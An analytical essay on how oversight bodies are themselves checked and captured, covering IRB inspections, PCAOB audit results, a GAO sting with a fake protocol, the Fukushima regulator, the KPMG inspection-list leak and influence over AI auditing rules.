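Outsiders cannot tell from an approval letter whether the committee discussed the protocol carefully or approved it without reading it. The table lists the usual ways to check whether a committee reviewed a project properly.

| Method | What the checker does | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting files | Reads the reviewer's minutes, procedures and a few cases | Skipped steps, missing members, late reviews | Bad judgement behind a tidy file |
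| Repeating the work | Judges the same case again, or takes the same measurement | False or careless results | Faults that fool both reviewers |
| Planting test cases | Submits a case with a known fault | Reviewers who do not look | Kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant |
| Peer review | Sends reviewers from elsewhere to ask questions | Weak practices that a specialist recognises | Habits that the whole profession shares |
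| Accreditation | Compares the reviewer with a published standard | Missing policies, staff or training | Whether the decisions are any good |

### Inspecting the files

FDA and OHRP both inspect American IRBs. FDA sends one or more inspectors, who interview staff and members. They also read up to three research protocols and up to a year of minutes. OHRP sends a team of eight to ten, who examine 30 to 50 studies and at least six months of minutes, and sit in on one or two meetings. GAO counted both agencies' inspections for the fiscal years 2010 to 2021.

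| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| IRBs it oversees (April 2021) | 1,481 | 2,149 |
| Routine inspections over 12 years | 1,469 | 29 |
| Inspections for cause, such as a complaint | 130 | 59 |
| Average per year, both kinds | 133 | 7 |
| Share of organisations inspected in a year | About 13% | Under 1% |

OHRP aims for three or four routine inspections a year. It oversees the boards of about 1,640 organisations, so visiting each one once would take roughly 410 years at four a year. OHRP told GAO that it had not shifted resources to do more routine inspections partly because recent ones had found no major systemic problems. GAO answered that OHRP might be finding few problems because it inspected so few boards.

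FDA gave its most serious classification to 4% of its inspections, while OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 52% of its routine inspections. These figures are not directly comparable, because the agencies visited different boards and FDA has a milder category for objectionable practices. The number of files inspectors read must also affect what they find. If one in ten of a board's approvals is unsound, an inspector who picks three at random has a 73% chance of seeing no unsound approvals. For a team that reads 40, the chance is about 1.5%.

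The most common complaints in FDA's warning letters concerned inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Some of OHRP's findings concerned the substance of reviews, such as boards approving research without enough information about the risks. Serious consequences were rare. Over the 12 years, FDA restricted the work of eight boards and OHRP imposed no restrictions, though two organisations chose to dissolve their boards after an inspection.

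Both agencies also relied on poor data to choose whom to inspect. They give weight to the number of protocols a board handles, which boards report themselves and OHRP does not verify. One organisation with eight boards reported their combined total for each one, so each looked far busier than it was.

GAO made four recommendations, and GAO has since tracked what happened to them.

| Recommendation | Status in December 2025 |
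|---|---|
| OHRP should make sure that boards report accurate protocol counts | Open, partially addressed. OHRP had revised its form but was waiting for its leaders to review it |
| OHRP should assess every year whether it inspects enough boards | Open. OHRP was developing a new way to choose boards, and expected staff cuts to affect progress |
| FDA should make the same yearly assessment | Open, partially addressed. GAO expected to close it after reading FDA's revised procedures |
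| The health department should consult on ways to measure IRBs' effectiveness, and adopt them as appropriate | Closed as implemented |

GAO closed the last recommendation because the department had held the consultations. The department adopted no new measure, so nobody knows much more about how effective IRBs are than they did in 2023.

FDA's assessment found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research FDA regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. FDA now plans to inspect every independent board at least once in five years, with no fixed timetable for other boards. Inspecting all boards that often would require more than 300 routine inspections a year, three times the current number. FDA's choice is reasonable, since a careless decision by a very busy board can affect patients at hundreds of sites, but a small hospital's board could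 go a very long time without an inspection.

### Reopening finished audits

The PCAOB, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies, examines individual cases much more closely. Its inspectors reopen parts of a finished audit and decide whether the evidence in the file supported the auditor's opinion. They inspect the largest firms every year and the rest at least once every three years.

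The most closely watched result is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning that the firm signed its opinion on the company's accounts or its internal controls over financial reporting without enough appropriate evidence to support it. The PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were materially wrong. If an auditor never checked the stock in a warehouse, for example, the client's stock figures may still be correct. This distinction lets inspectors criticise bad work without waiting for a company to collapse.

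*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates for the six largest firms, which the PCAOB published in August 2026.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
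| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects because they look risky and only some at random, so the failure rate across all of a firm's audits is probably lower than these figures. Smaller firms tend to do worse. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) puts the failure rate at 39% for all the audits inspected in 2024, down from nearly half the year before.

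### Better audits or softer inspectors?

A falling deficiency rate can mean that auditors have improved or that inspectors have become more lenient. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, examines both possibilities in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

Kramer calculates that if the Big Four had kept improving at their earlier pace, their combined rate for 2025 would have been 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year, rather than 8%. He puts the odds that luck alone produced the drop from 2024 at 1 in 14,000. An AI model did that second calculation and Kramer checked it. Luck alone is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but inspectors could have produced the same drop by choosing less risky audits.

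Kramer suspects that somebody removed findings before publication. A firm has 30 days to dispute a draft of its report before the PCAOB's board, which can change the draft. The firm can then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a review. The SEC, which has been able to remove PCAOB members at will since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, had recently replaced all but one of them. All four firms' reports carried the same date in 2025, but the 2026 dates were spread over nine weeks, with EY's last. EY also had the steepest fall. The PCAOB's chair used to work at EY, and Kramer wants confirmation that the chair took no part in any dispute over its report. He has no direct evidence that anyone removed a finding, and he calls any explanation speculative because the law keeps the process secret.

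EY gave Ho and Flook an innocent explanation, saying that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) also reports that PCAOB inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage firms' audits they selected in 2025. The inspectors therefore cannot have stopped looking for faults altogether, but this does not answer Kramer's narrower suspicion about the biggest firms.

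I don't think the published figures can settle this, but the draft reports could. Kramer notes that firms are free to show their findings to the audit committees of the companies they audit. A separate team could also test this by inspecting a random sample of the same audits without knowing the first inspectors' conclusions, though nobody seems to be planning to do so.

### The PCAOB in late 2026

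The PCAOB is about to change what it inspects. A new standard, QC 1000, will require audit firms to design quality-control procedures and report on them to the PCAOB every year. In September, the board voted to relax the standard (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the changes in November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*).

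Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* describes the standard as the foundation of the chair's plan to look less at individual audit files and more at firms' systems of quality control. In April the chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had also suggested using firms' own assessments to identify risky clients. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that he said doing so could mean inspecting more individual audits.

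Inspectors have good reason to look at systems. If a firm trains its staff badly, the same mistake will turn up in hundreds of audits, and correcting the training does more good than criticising three of those audits. But a firm can have excellent procedures that its staff ignore, and inspectors discover this by reading files. The public would also probably learn less from inspections of systems. As the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG, the law forbids it to publish criticisms of a firm's quality control unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. However, the PCAOB must publish a deficiency in an individual audit straight away.

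The organisation's 2026 budget also fell by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB*. In 2025 it brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors, down from 51 the year before, and penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). In November 2026 it reorganised its enforcement staff into five specialised units (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). It is too early to tell whether the reorganisation will reverse the decline in enforcement.

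### Repeating the work

A PCAOB inspector depends on the file the auditor kept, but someone who repeats the work collects new evidence. Back-checks in Gujarat exposed false pollution readings this way. Repeating the work is the most convincing test when there is a fact to measure.

The result of such a test is harder to interpret when reviewers make a judgement, as with the animal experiments that Plous and Herzog sent to second committees. Repeating an ethics review is more informative if the second reviewers explain their reasons and look things up for themselves. If they find a published warning that the first committee overlooked, they can fault the first review without having to argue about whose values are better.

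### Planting a fake study

Planted cases avoid this difficulty because the person who plants the fault knows the right answer. The best-known test of IRBs took place in 2008 and 2009. Kutz (2009), who ran special investigations at GAO, described it to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. His team invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a gel for surgeons to leave inside women after an operation. They sent the protocol for the gel to three independent boards chosen for their light paperwork.

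One board approved the study by seven votes to none after asking for a consent form that a ten-year-old could read. The board recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had cleared it for sale, and nobody at the board searched the FDA's online database, which had no record of it. The board also never saw the animal studies mentioned in the protocol.

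The other two boards rejected the protocol. One asked for the results of the animal studies, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. A member of one board called the protocol the riskiest thing he had ever seen there. But neither board noticed that the licence was forged or that the company did not exist. The planted case therefore tested both safety review and identity checks, and these boards passed only the first.

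GAO also tested the health department. The team set up a fake IRB with a mailbox for an office, registered it with the department and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol for a trial involving invasive surgery, which the team declined to review. The department then approved the fake device company's assurance, a declaration an institution must file before it can receive federal money for research on people. The law required officials to consider whether the board named in the assurance was adequate. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and assurances a month, and officials told GAO that closer checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff.

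Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* identifies the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, of Colorado Springs. Coast called the operation illegal and unnecessary, but agreed to stop taking new studies and replace its chair. It soon closed. The head of a competing board said the test had found one bad board in a system that was working. Marjorie Speers, who ran the main accreditor of American research programmes, disagreed. Based on the applications she had seen, she thought some hospital and university boards could have made the same mistake.

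GAO's test proved that the system could fail, but three boards are too few to show how often. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, one failure in three would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. But it chose them for their light paperwork, which may have made failure more likely.

To measure how often its committee misses problems, an institution needs many more planted cases. Even if a committee catches ten out of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The cases should also vary, because a committee that has seen one forged licence will start checking licences. A planted protocol takes up reviewers' time, and somebody has to withdraw it before anyone acts on it. These drawbacks are modest, and I find it odd that the method has remained so rare.

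### Peer review and accreditation

Only a specialist can tell when a competent-looking reviewer has asked the wrong questions. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends missions of specialists from other countries to nuclear regulators. They compare the host's laws and practices with the agency's safety standards, interview staff, and make recommendations. A second mission usually follows a few years later to see what has changed.

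The missions come only by invitation, so a government that fears the result can avoid one. The visitors also depend heavily on what their hosts show them, and may be reluctant to embarrass colleagues who could soon be reviewing them. In 2007 a mission to Japan noted that the nuclear regulator belonged to the same ministry as the agency that promoted nuclear power, but judged it effectively independent and suggested that the law could make this clearer. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, a commission of the Japanese parliament concluded that the regulator had not been independent at all.

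Accreditation often includes a peer visit, but its purpose is to decide whether an organisation meets a standard. The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP), the only active accreditor of American research-protection programmes, has accredited about 200 organisations. An applicant first compares its policies with AAHRPP's standards. Specialists from other institutions then visit to read the policies and ask staff whether they understand them. GAO found that initial accreditation cost between about $13,000 and $91,000, depending on the number of studies.

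Several accredited boards told GAO that the process helped them fill gaps in their procedures. But some experts GAO consulted pointed out that the visitors do not audit the board's meetings or decisions or speak to research participants. FDA and OHRP officials knew of no evidence that accreditation improves a board's quality.

Speers told Relias Media that none of the three boards in the undercover test had AAHRPP accreditation, and that the independent boards it accredits are supposed to check researchers' credentials. An accredited board might therefore have spotted the forged licence. But two of the three boards rejected the dangerous study, so the lack of accreditation does not by itself explain the third board's carelessness. An accreditor could test whether accredited boards review more carefully by sending the same fake protocols to accredited and unaccredited boards.

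### Permanent regulators of regulators

In Britain, the Professional Standards Authority oversees the bodies that regulate doctors, nurses and other health professionals, and it can review their work without being invited. It assesses each regulator's performance against published standards and reads the final decisions of the regulators' disciplinary panels. If a panel has been too lenient to protect the public, the Authority can appeal to the courts, so it can get a bad decision corrected as well as criticise the procedure behind it.

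The Legal Services Board does a similar job for the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales. In October 2023 one of them, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, closed the law firm Axiom Ince after more than £60 million of clients' money went missing. The Board commissioned an independent review, which found a year later that the regulator had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently, and had not taken all the steps it could or should have. The regulator disputed parts of the review, and the Board began enforcement action against it.

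A voluntary peer review would have had no power to do that. But the Board already assessed the regulator's performance regularly, and those assessments did not prevent the loss. Its most thorough examination of how the regulator handled a firm came after the clients' money had disappeared.

### How many files to check

Inspections and repeat reviews also deter reviewers from cheating if the checkers look at enough files. Suppose a reviewer gains $20,000 by passing a bad file and loses $500,000 if somebody catches her. On average, she profits from passing the file only if her chance of being caught is below 4%, because 4% of $500,000 is $20,000.

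A checker who opens a bad file may not recognise the fault. If a back-check finds the fault only half the time, the checkers have to examine more than 8% of files to give her a 4% chance of being caught. In general:

share of files to check > gain ÷ (penalty × chance that a check finds the fault)

The share of files that must be checked rises quickly as the penalty shrinks. A reviewer who could lose only $100,000, perhaps because her firm has no more than that, would have to face a 20% chance of being caught, which means checking over 40% of files.

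Reviewers who frequently cheat are harder to deter if the penalty is the same for one bad file as for ten. If checkers examine 8% of files, a reviewer who passes ten bad files in a year has about a one in three chance of being caught, so she expects to lose about $168,000, which is less than the $200,000 she gains. The checkers would have to examine about 10% of files to deter her. A penalty for each bad file would solve the problem without extra checks.

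Real inspection rates can be far below these levels. The FDA inspects about 13% of IRB organisations in a year and reads up to three protocols at each. For a board with 500 protocols, any particular one has less than a 0.1% chance of being read each year. If an inspector who reads a faulty protocol finds the fault half the time, the penalty needed to deter a $20,000 gain is about $51 million. FDA inspections can still encourage boards to keep good minutes, since inspectors always read those, but they can hardly deter a board from approving one client's trial without proper review.

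The calculation assumes that the reviewer cannot predict which files the checkers will open. If she can, she will take care over those and neglect the rest, so the choice has to stay secret. KPMG staff obtained the PCAOB's confidential inspection plans so that they could take extra care over the audits due for inspection. The calculation also assumes that she weighs the risk of being caught. Most bad reviews probably come from haste or ignorance, and a threat does little to improve the work of a reviewer who doesn't know that she has missed something.

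### Why procedure is easier to test than protection

All these methods work best on things that leave a record. Two inspectors who read the same minutes will agree on whether enough members attended, but may well disagree on whether a 2% risk of liver damage was worth taking. SACHRP notes that FDA's inspectors are unlikely to cite a board for misjudging the balance of risks and benefits, although the rules require boards to judge it. It adds that reasonable boards can reach different decisions on the same protocol because they weigh the same ethical principles differently.

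One case shows how hard it is for an inspector to judge the substance of a review. Between 2004 and 2009, hospitals at 22 American sites gave premature babies either a higher or a lower level of oxygen, both within the accepted guidelines, to learn which better prevented an eye disease that can cause blindness. Babies on the lower level had less eye disease, but significantly more of them died. In 2013 OHRP found that the consent forms approved by the lead site's IRB failed to describe these reasonably foreseeable risks. It then put its enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance on which risks count as reasonably foreseeable. Ten years later the guidance was still not final.

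Checking procedure has some value, because a board that never meets is unlikely to protect anyone. But reviewers may start working to pass inspections. SACHRP compares this to schools teaching to the test and warns that it can worsen performance on whatever isn't measured.

Counting injuries would seem to be the obvious alternative. But patients can be hurt in a trial that a board was right to approve, and a reckless trial can end without harm. The researchers, the sponsor and the hospital also affect what happens. A useful measure of outcomes would need at least the following:

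1. *A definition of preventable harm.* Specialists would have to decide whether the board could have foreseen the injury from what it knew or could easily have found out. They should not know which board approved the trial.
2. *Reports that do not depend on the researchers alone.* Officials considered a central federal database of adverse events when they revised the Common Rule, but dropped it after many people objected, partly because the reports would come from such varied sources.
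3. *The number of people at risk.* Ten injuries mean something different among 200 patients and among 20,000. OHRP does not systematically collect the number of participants or the level of risk for each board.
4. *A fair comparison.* Boards that handle cancer trials will see more deaths than boards that handle surveys. Nobody could ethically leave trials without review, but officials could assign some at random to ordinary review and others to review with, say, an independent search for known dangers.
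5. *Enough trials.* Suppose preventable serious harm occurs in 1% of trials and better review would halve that. A study would need about 4,700 trials in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Very few organisations could meet the last requirement, and a single containment institution never could. A laboratory with no escapes in ten years might still have an underlying rate of one every three or four years, so its record would not be enough to tell whether its safety committee was excellent or lucky.

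## Recognising capture

Tests can show that reviewers miss faults, but the remedy depends on why they miss them. Suppose a safety committee approves a dangerous experiment. The members may have misread the protocol, or had only an hour to read 400 pages. They may have understood the risk and honestly agreed with the laboratory that the research was worth it. Or the committee may have undergone *capture*, in which a reviewer's decisions steadily shift towards the interests of those it reviews and away from its public purpose.

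A single approval can't show whether a committee is careless, underfunded, in honest agreement with the laboratory, or captured by it, but a long run of decisions sometimes can. Ordinary mistakes go in both directions, so a careless committee will also refuse some safe projects. An underfunded committee should improve when it gets more staff. Members who honestly agree with a laboratory should approve the same experiment when it comes from a laboratory they dislike. If the mistakes mostly favour one laboratory, and continue when the committee has enough time and money, capture becomes more likely.

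Capture and overwork can overlap as causes of wrong approvals. Overworked reviewers may approve things by default, which helps the operator even if it has done nothing to influence them. An operator may also lobby to keep its reviewer's budget small. Accidents expose wrong approvals, while wrong refusals usually stay hidden, so a list of known mistakes makes almost any reviewer look too lenient towards operators. Repeating the review of a random sample of approvals and refusals avoids this bias.

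### Stigler and the truck limits

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. An industry with enough political influence will try to use the government's power to coerce, which companies lack. It will often prefer a rule that keeps out competitors over a cash subsidy, which it would have to share with every newcomer. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since the board's creation in 1938.

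Stigler also examined the limits that American states put on truck weights in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances. He found that states with shorter average rail journeys had stricter limits, as one would expect if the railways had influenced the rules.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, describe an innocent explanation. Sparsely populated states tend to have long rail journeys, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety could have produced the same pattern. Stigler's theory also fitted awkwardly with later events, since the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade.

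### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture far too readily, often just because an industry gained from a rule. They would require evidence of three things:

1. *A public interest.* The accuser has to say what it was, in terms that other people could challenge.
2. *A shift.* Policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
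3. *Intent and action.* The industry wanted the shift and did something that plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The first requirement is often the hardest to meet, because there is a respectable argument for almost any policy. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the purpose written into a statute can serve as the standard. An ethics committee's charter could be used in the same way.

Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will leave some real capture undiagnosed. That is reasonable for a scholar, but someone who must decide whether to rely on a safety committee may want to act before there is such proof, for example by ordering repeat reviews, which are unfair to no one if the suspicion is wrong.

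Capture also comes in degrees. Under *weak* capture, the public gets less from regulation than it should but is still better off than with none. Under *strong* capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and strong capture is far less common. If so, evidence of capture is usually a reason to reform a review body rather than abolish it.

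### Capture without a bargain

Regulators can come to favour an industry without expecting anything in return. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that this helps explain why American bank regulators so often gave banks what they wanted before the financial crisis. In his account, people are more likely to accept a view from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone in their social circle.

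Kwak cites experiments in which such ties changed how people behaved. In one, the experimenters randomly labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their answers to a trivia quiz, and other players then offered the stars more money. He also describes a visit to a large financial institution in 2010 by staff of a new consumer protection bureau. When an executive introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regulator, thinking the employee was one of the visitors, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

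Players in a laboratory game have little information besides status, while regulators also read evidence, so the experiments cannot show how much status matters in a real decision. Kwak concedes that cultural capture is usually impossible to prove, because there is always another possible explanation for a person's belief. Engstrom (2013) makes the deeper objection that once capture no longer requires a material reward, it starts to look like the ordinary process by which people accept some ideas and reject others.

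An institution could test for capture on a small scale by giving reviewers the same technical argument with and without the operator's name on it, and checking whether the name changes their conclusions.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the plant's owner, TEPCO, was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

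Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission. Its ten members held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as regulatory capture. The commission's 2012 report included the following evidence:

- TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions.
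- The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was supposed to double-check the ministry's safety reviews, told operators that they need not plan for a long blackout. It then asked the operators to write the justification.
- TEPCO fought new safety rules through the power companies' federation, because the rules could interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

This comes unusually close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The regulators had a duty to protect the public but repeatedly put off measures that would have done so, and the industry worked to bring about those delays. It is harder to say how much of the shift the industry caused. The ministry wanted nuclear power for its own reasons, so NISA's officials may sometimes have been pleasing their superiors rather than TEPCO. beSpacific's *Report* reproduces a passage in which the commission blamed the organisational and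 regulatory system more than individual incompetence.

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. The new authority is attached to the environment ministry, and the prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. The law restricts its staff's return to ministries that promote nuclear power.

The American Nuclear Society's *Japan launches nuclear safety agency* reported that the agency's first commissioners included the seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki. Power companies complained that he was too strict about earthquakes, and he left when his term ended in 2014. One of the commissioners who joined that year had received research money from the nuclear industry.

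Fourteen reactors had restarted by August 2025, according to the economy ministry (METI) page *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*. In November 2024 the authority refused a restart for the first time, because the operator of the Tsuruga 2 reactor could not rule out an active fault beneath it. The decision shows that the new regulator can turn down a power company, but nobody knows how many restarts it should have refused.

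After the reform, the regulator still needed the industry's specialists. CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, complains that the regulator borrows staff from companies it oversees and has them work on licensing. The law restricts staff from moving back to the ministries, but a borrowed engineer may still expect to return to her company.

### KPMG and the inspection list

The bodies that oversee reviewers are also vulnerable to capture. In 2014, KPMG received about twice as many criticisms in PCAOB inspections as its competitors did on average. It then hired people who knew the board's plans.

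1. *May 2015.* Brian Sweet left the PCAOB to become a partner at KPMG, and took confidential files with him. Within days, senior partners asked him which audits the board would inspect that year, and he told them. Prosecutors said that one of the partners, David Middendorf, told Sweet to remember who paid him.
2. *Summer 2015.* Cynthia Holder, who still worked at the PCAOB, gave Sweet confidential information while she was seeking a job at KPMG. The firm hired her.
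3. *March 2016.* Jeffrey Wada, another PCAOB employee, told Holder which of KPMG's bank audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG secretly reviewed some of them again while it could still add to the files.
4. *Early 2017.* Wada leaked a preliminary list for that year and then a nearly complete one. He also sent Holder his CV. A KPMG partner learned that her own audit was on the list and reported the leak, and the firm told the authorities.

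KPMG dismissed six people in April 2017, including its head of audit. In 2019 it paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors in internal training exams. Holder pleaded guilty and received eight months in prison. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of fraud, and the judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day and Wada to nine months. The courts later vacated both convictions after an appeals court ruled in another case that a regulator's confidential plans were not property under the fraud laws.

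The evidence of what KPMG intended and did is much stronger than in most suspected cases of capture. The evidence that the PCAOB's decisions shifted is weaker, because the board kept criticising KPMG's audits and nobody showed that its members had favoured the firm. A few employees made the inspections less reliable without capturing the whole institution.

KPMG neither appointed the board's members nor controlled its budget, so better rules on appointments and pay would not have prevented the leak. A ban on joining a recently inspected firm would have removed the job offers that drew Sweet and Holder. It would have been less useful against Wada, who leaked the lists while still in his post. Letting fewer people see the full list might have stopped him. The board could also have put a different false entry in each reader's list, so that a firm's sudden interest in one of these audits would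 identify the source.

### Signs and innocent explanations

Most outsiders will never see an internal email about a leaked list, and have to judge from signs that also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | A closer check | Does it predict bad decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few refusals | Applicants repair or withdraw weak projects first | Compare first and final versions, or plant a bad project | Not shown |
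| Staff move between reviewer and operator | Few people have the skills | Compare a reviewer's decisions on her future employer with her other decisions | In some settings; in others the opposite |
| The reviewed party drafts the standard | It knows the technology best | Find out who asked for each exception, and who objected | Japan is a warning, but one case gives no rate |
| Advance notice of inspections | Inspectors need certain staff and records to be available | Compare with surprise visits | It can spoil the result, but doesn't show that the inspector is captured |
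| Findings soften between draft and final | The operator corrected a mistake | Read the evidence for each change | Not shown |

The sign of capture with the best evidence is staff moving to the firms they assess. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Other inventors cited those patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker applications through. Jess Cornaggia and colleagues found a similar pattern among credit rating analysts, who tended to give a company better ratings shortly before they went to work for it.

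Ed deHaan and colleagues found roughly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission. They followed 336 of its lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend such cases had generally been tougher than their colleagues, although there was some evidence of leniency in a subset of cases.

These results are compatible. A patent examiner can please a future employer by granting its patent. A law firm that defends companies wants to hire someone who has shown she can win, so a lenient record hurts her chances. The kind of employer reviewers hope to join therefore matters, and a simple count of departures is weak evidence of capture. An institution can require reviewers to report any talks about a job immediately and to give up cases that involve the possible employer.

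Softened findings are harder to interpret. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed a bank examiner, Carmen Segarra, who said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman Sachs lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors argued that Goldman did have a policy. A judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without settling who was right. If a reviewer keeps every draft and records the reason for each change, an outsider can at least tell whether a finding was changed to correct an error or to favour the institution under review.

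### Influence over AI rules and audits

Research on AI companies has documented many attempts at influence, but rarely their effects. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 "mechanisms" of capture, ranging from lobbying to hype, and recorded 249 instances.

The numbers depend heavily on which articles Birhane and colleagues read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection they had gathered themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. Two people labelled each article, and for 35 of the 100 they had no mechanism in common before they discussed their differences. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their catalogue can help show where to look, but most of it concerns what companies did, and diagnosing capture also requires evidence that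 a decision changed.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which industry helped to draft, is a possible example of capture. According to one report, the code grew weaker at each stage until its human rights protections became optional. Comparing the successive drafts with the companies' comments would help to show whether the companies caused this.

AI auditing already shows some of the signs in the table, such as staff moving between developers and auditors. For example, AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, used to be a senior adviser at OpenAI (Rozenshtein and Brundage 2026, *Scaling Laws*). His experience is useful to an auditor, and he left to work on independent oversight. Moves from auditors to developers are more worrying, and a New York State bill would let officials bar the staff of accredited AI verifiers from working for developers for a period.

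*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends such cooling-off periods in both directions, as well as disclosure of financial ties. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so possible future auditors are helping to shape the rules for auditors. They know what the work involves, and they also call for a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, a proposal that does little to serve their own interests.

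At least one audit has guarded against advance notice. When AVERI audited Google DeepMind, the arrangement kept Google from seeing the test prompts, according to MINT Research. A developer that can't see the prompts can't train its model to answer them, whereas KPMG was able to prepare its files for the inspectors.

In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, published a paper that warned of capture and "regulatory moats", which are rules that large companies can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot. These moats resemble the barriers to entry that Stigler described. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the paper also found that the industry's own proposals mostly deal with catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights.

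OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators inside leading developers, and Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas. Their support alone is poor evidence of capture, since a company may also want audits because it fears an accident or needs the public's trust. The details of a rule are better evidence. An Illinois law that will require audits from 2028 applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small rivals avoid the cost. A standard that only one company's safety method could meet would be much more suspicious.

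Defenders of the companies' influence usually argue that only the companies have the expertise, which is partly true. An article in Fortune (2026) that favours the FRONTIER Act acknowledges that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that even METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

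AI developers may themselves lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified tests, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Tech Policy Press argues that rules cannot be properly enforced if the only capable auditors work for the companies under audit. On that view, a shortage of outside experts is a reason to train and pay more of them.

Expertise also justifies less industry control than the defence implies. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, agree that governments struggle to turn legal aims into technical requirements, but warn that letting industry write the standards hands it decisions about values that belong to the public. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so this is a concession from inside the industry. A developer's engineers may be best able to estimate how often a safeguard fails, but that gives them no special right to decide how many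 failures everyone else should accept.

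## Acting on findings and ending the chain of review

An honest reviewer who finds a fault still needs a way to make the operator deal with it. The table lists the usual powers from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Example | How an operator can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The NSABB recommends rules for pathogen research | Ignore the advice |
| Require a public answer | The US transportation secretary has 90 days to reply in writing to the National Transportation Safety Board | Send a polite refusal |
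| Withhold approval | An IRB turns down a new trial | Try another board, or describe the project differently |
| Suspend work | The FDA puts a trial on hold | Go to court, or to friendly politicians |
| Withdraw a reviewer's licence | The PCAOB revokes an audit firm's registration | Hire another reviewer who is no better |

The weaker powers can be more useful than they seem. An official who must publicly answer a safety recommendation leaves a signed record of her reasons, and she knows people will read it if there is an accident. Withholding approval is usually easier than suspending work, because no patients depend on a trial that has not begun.

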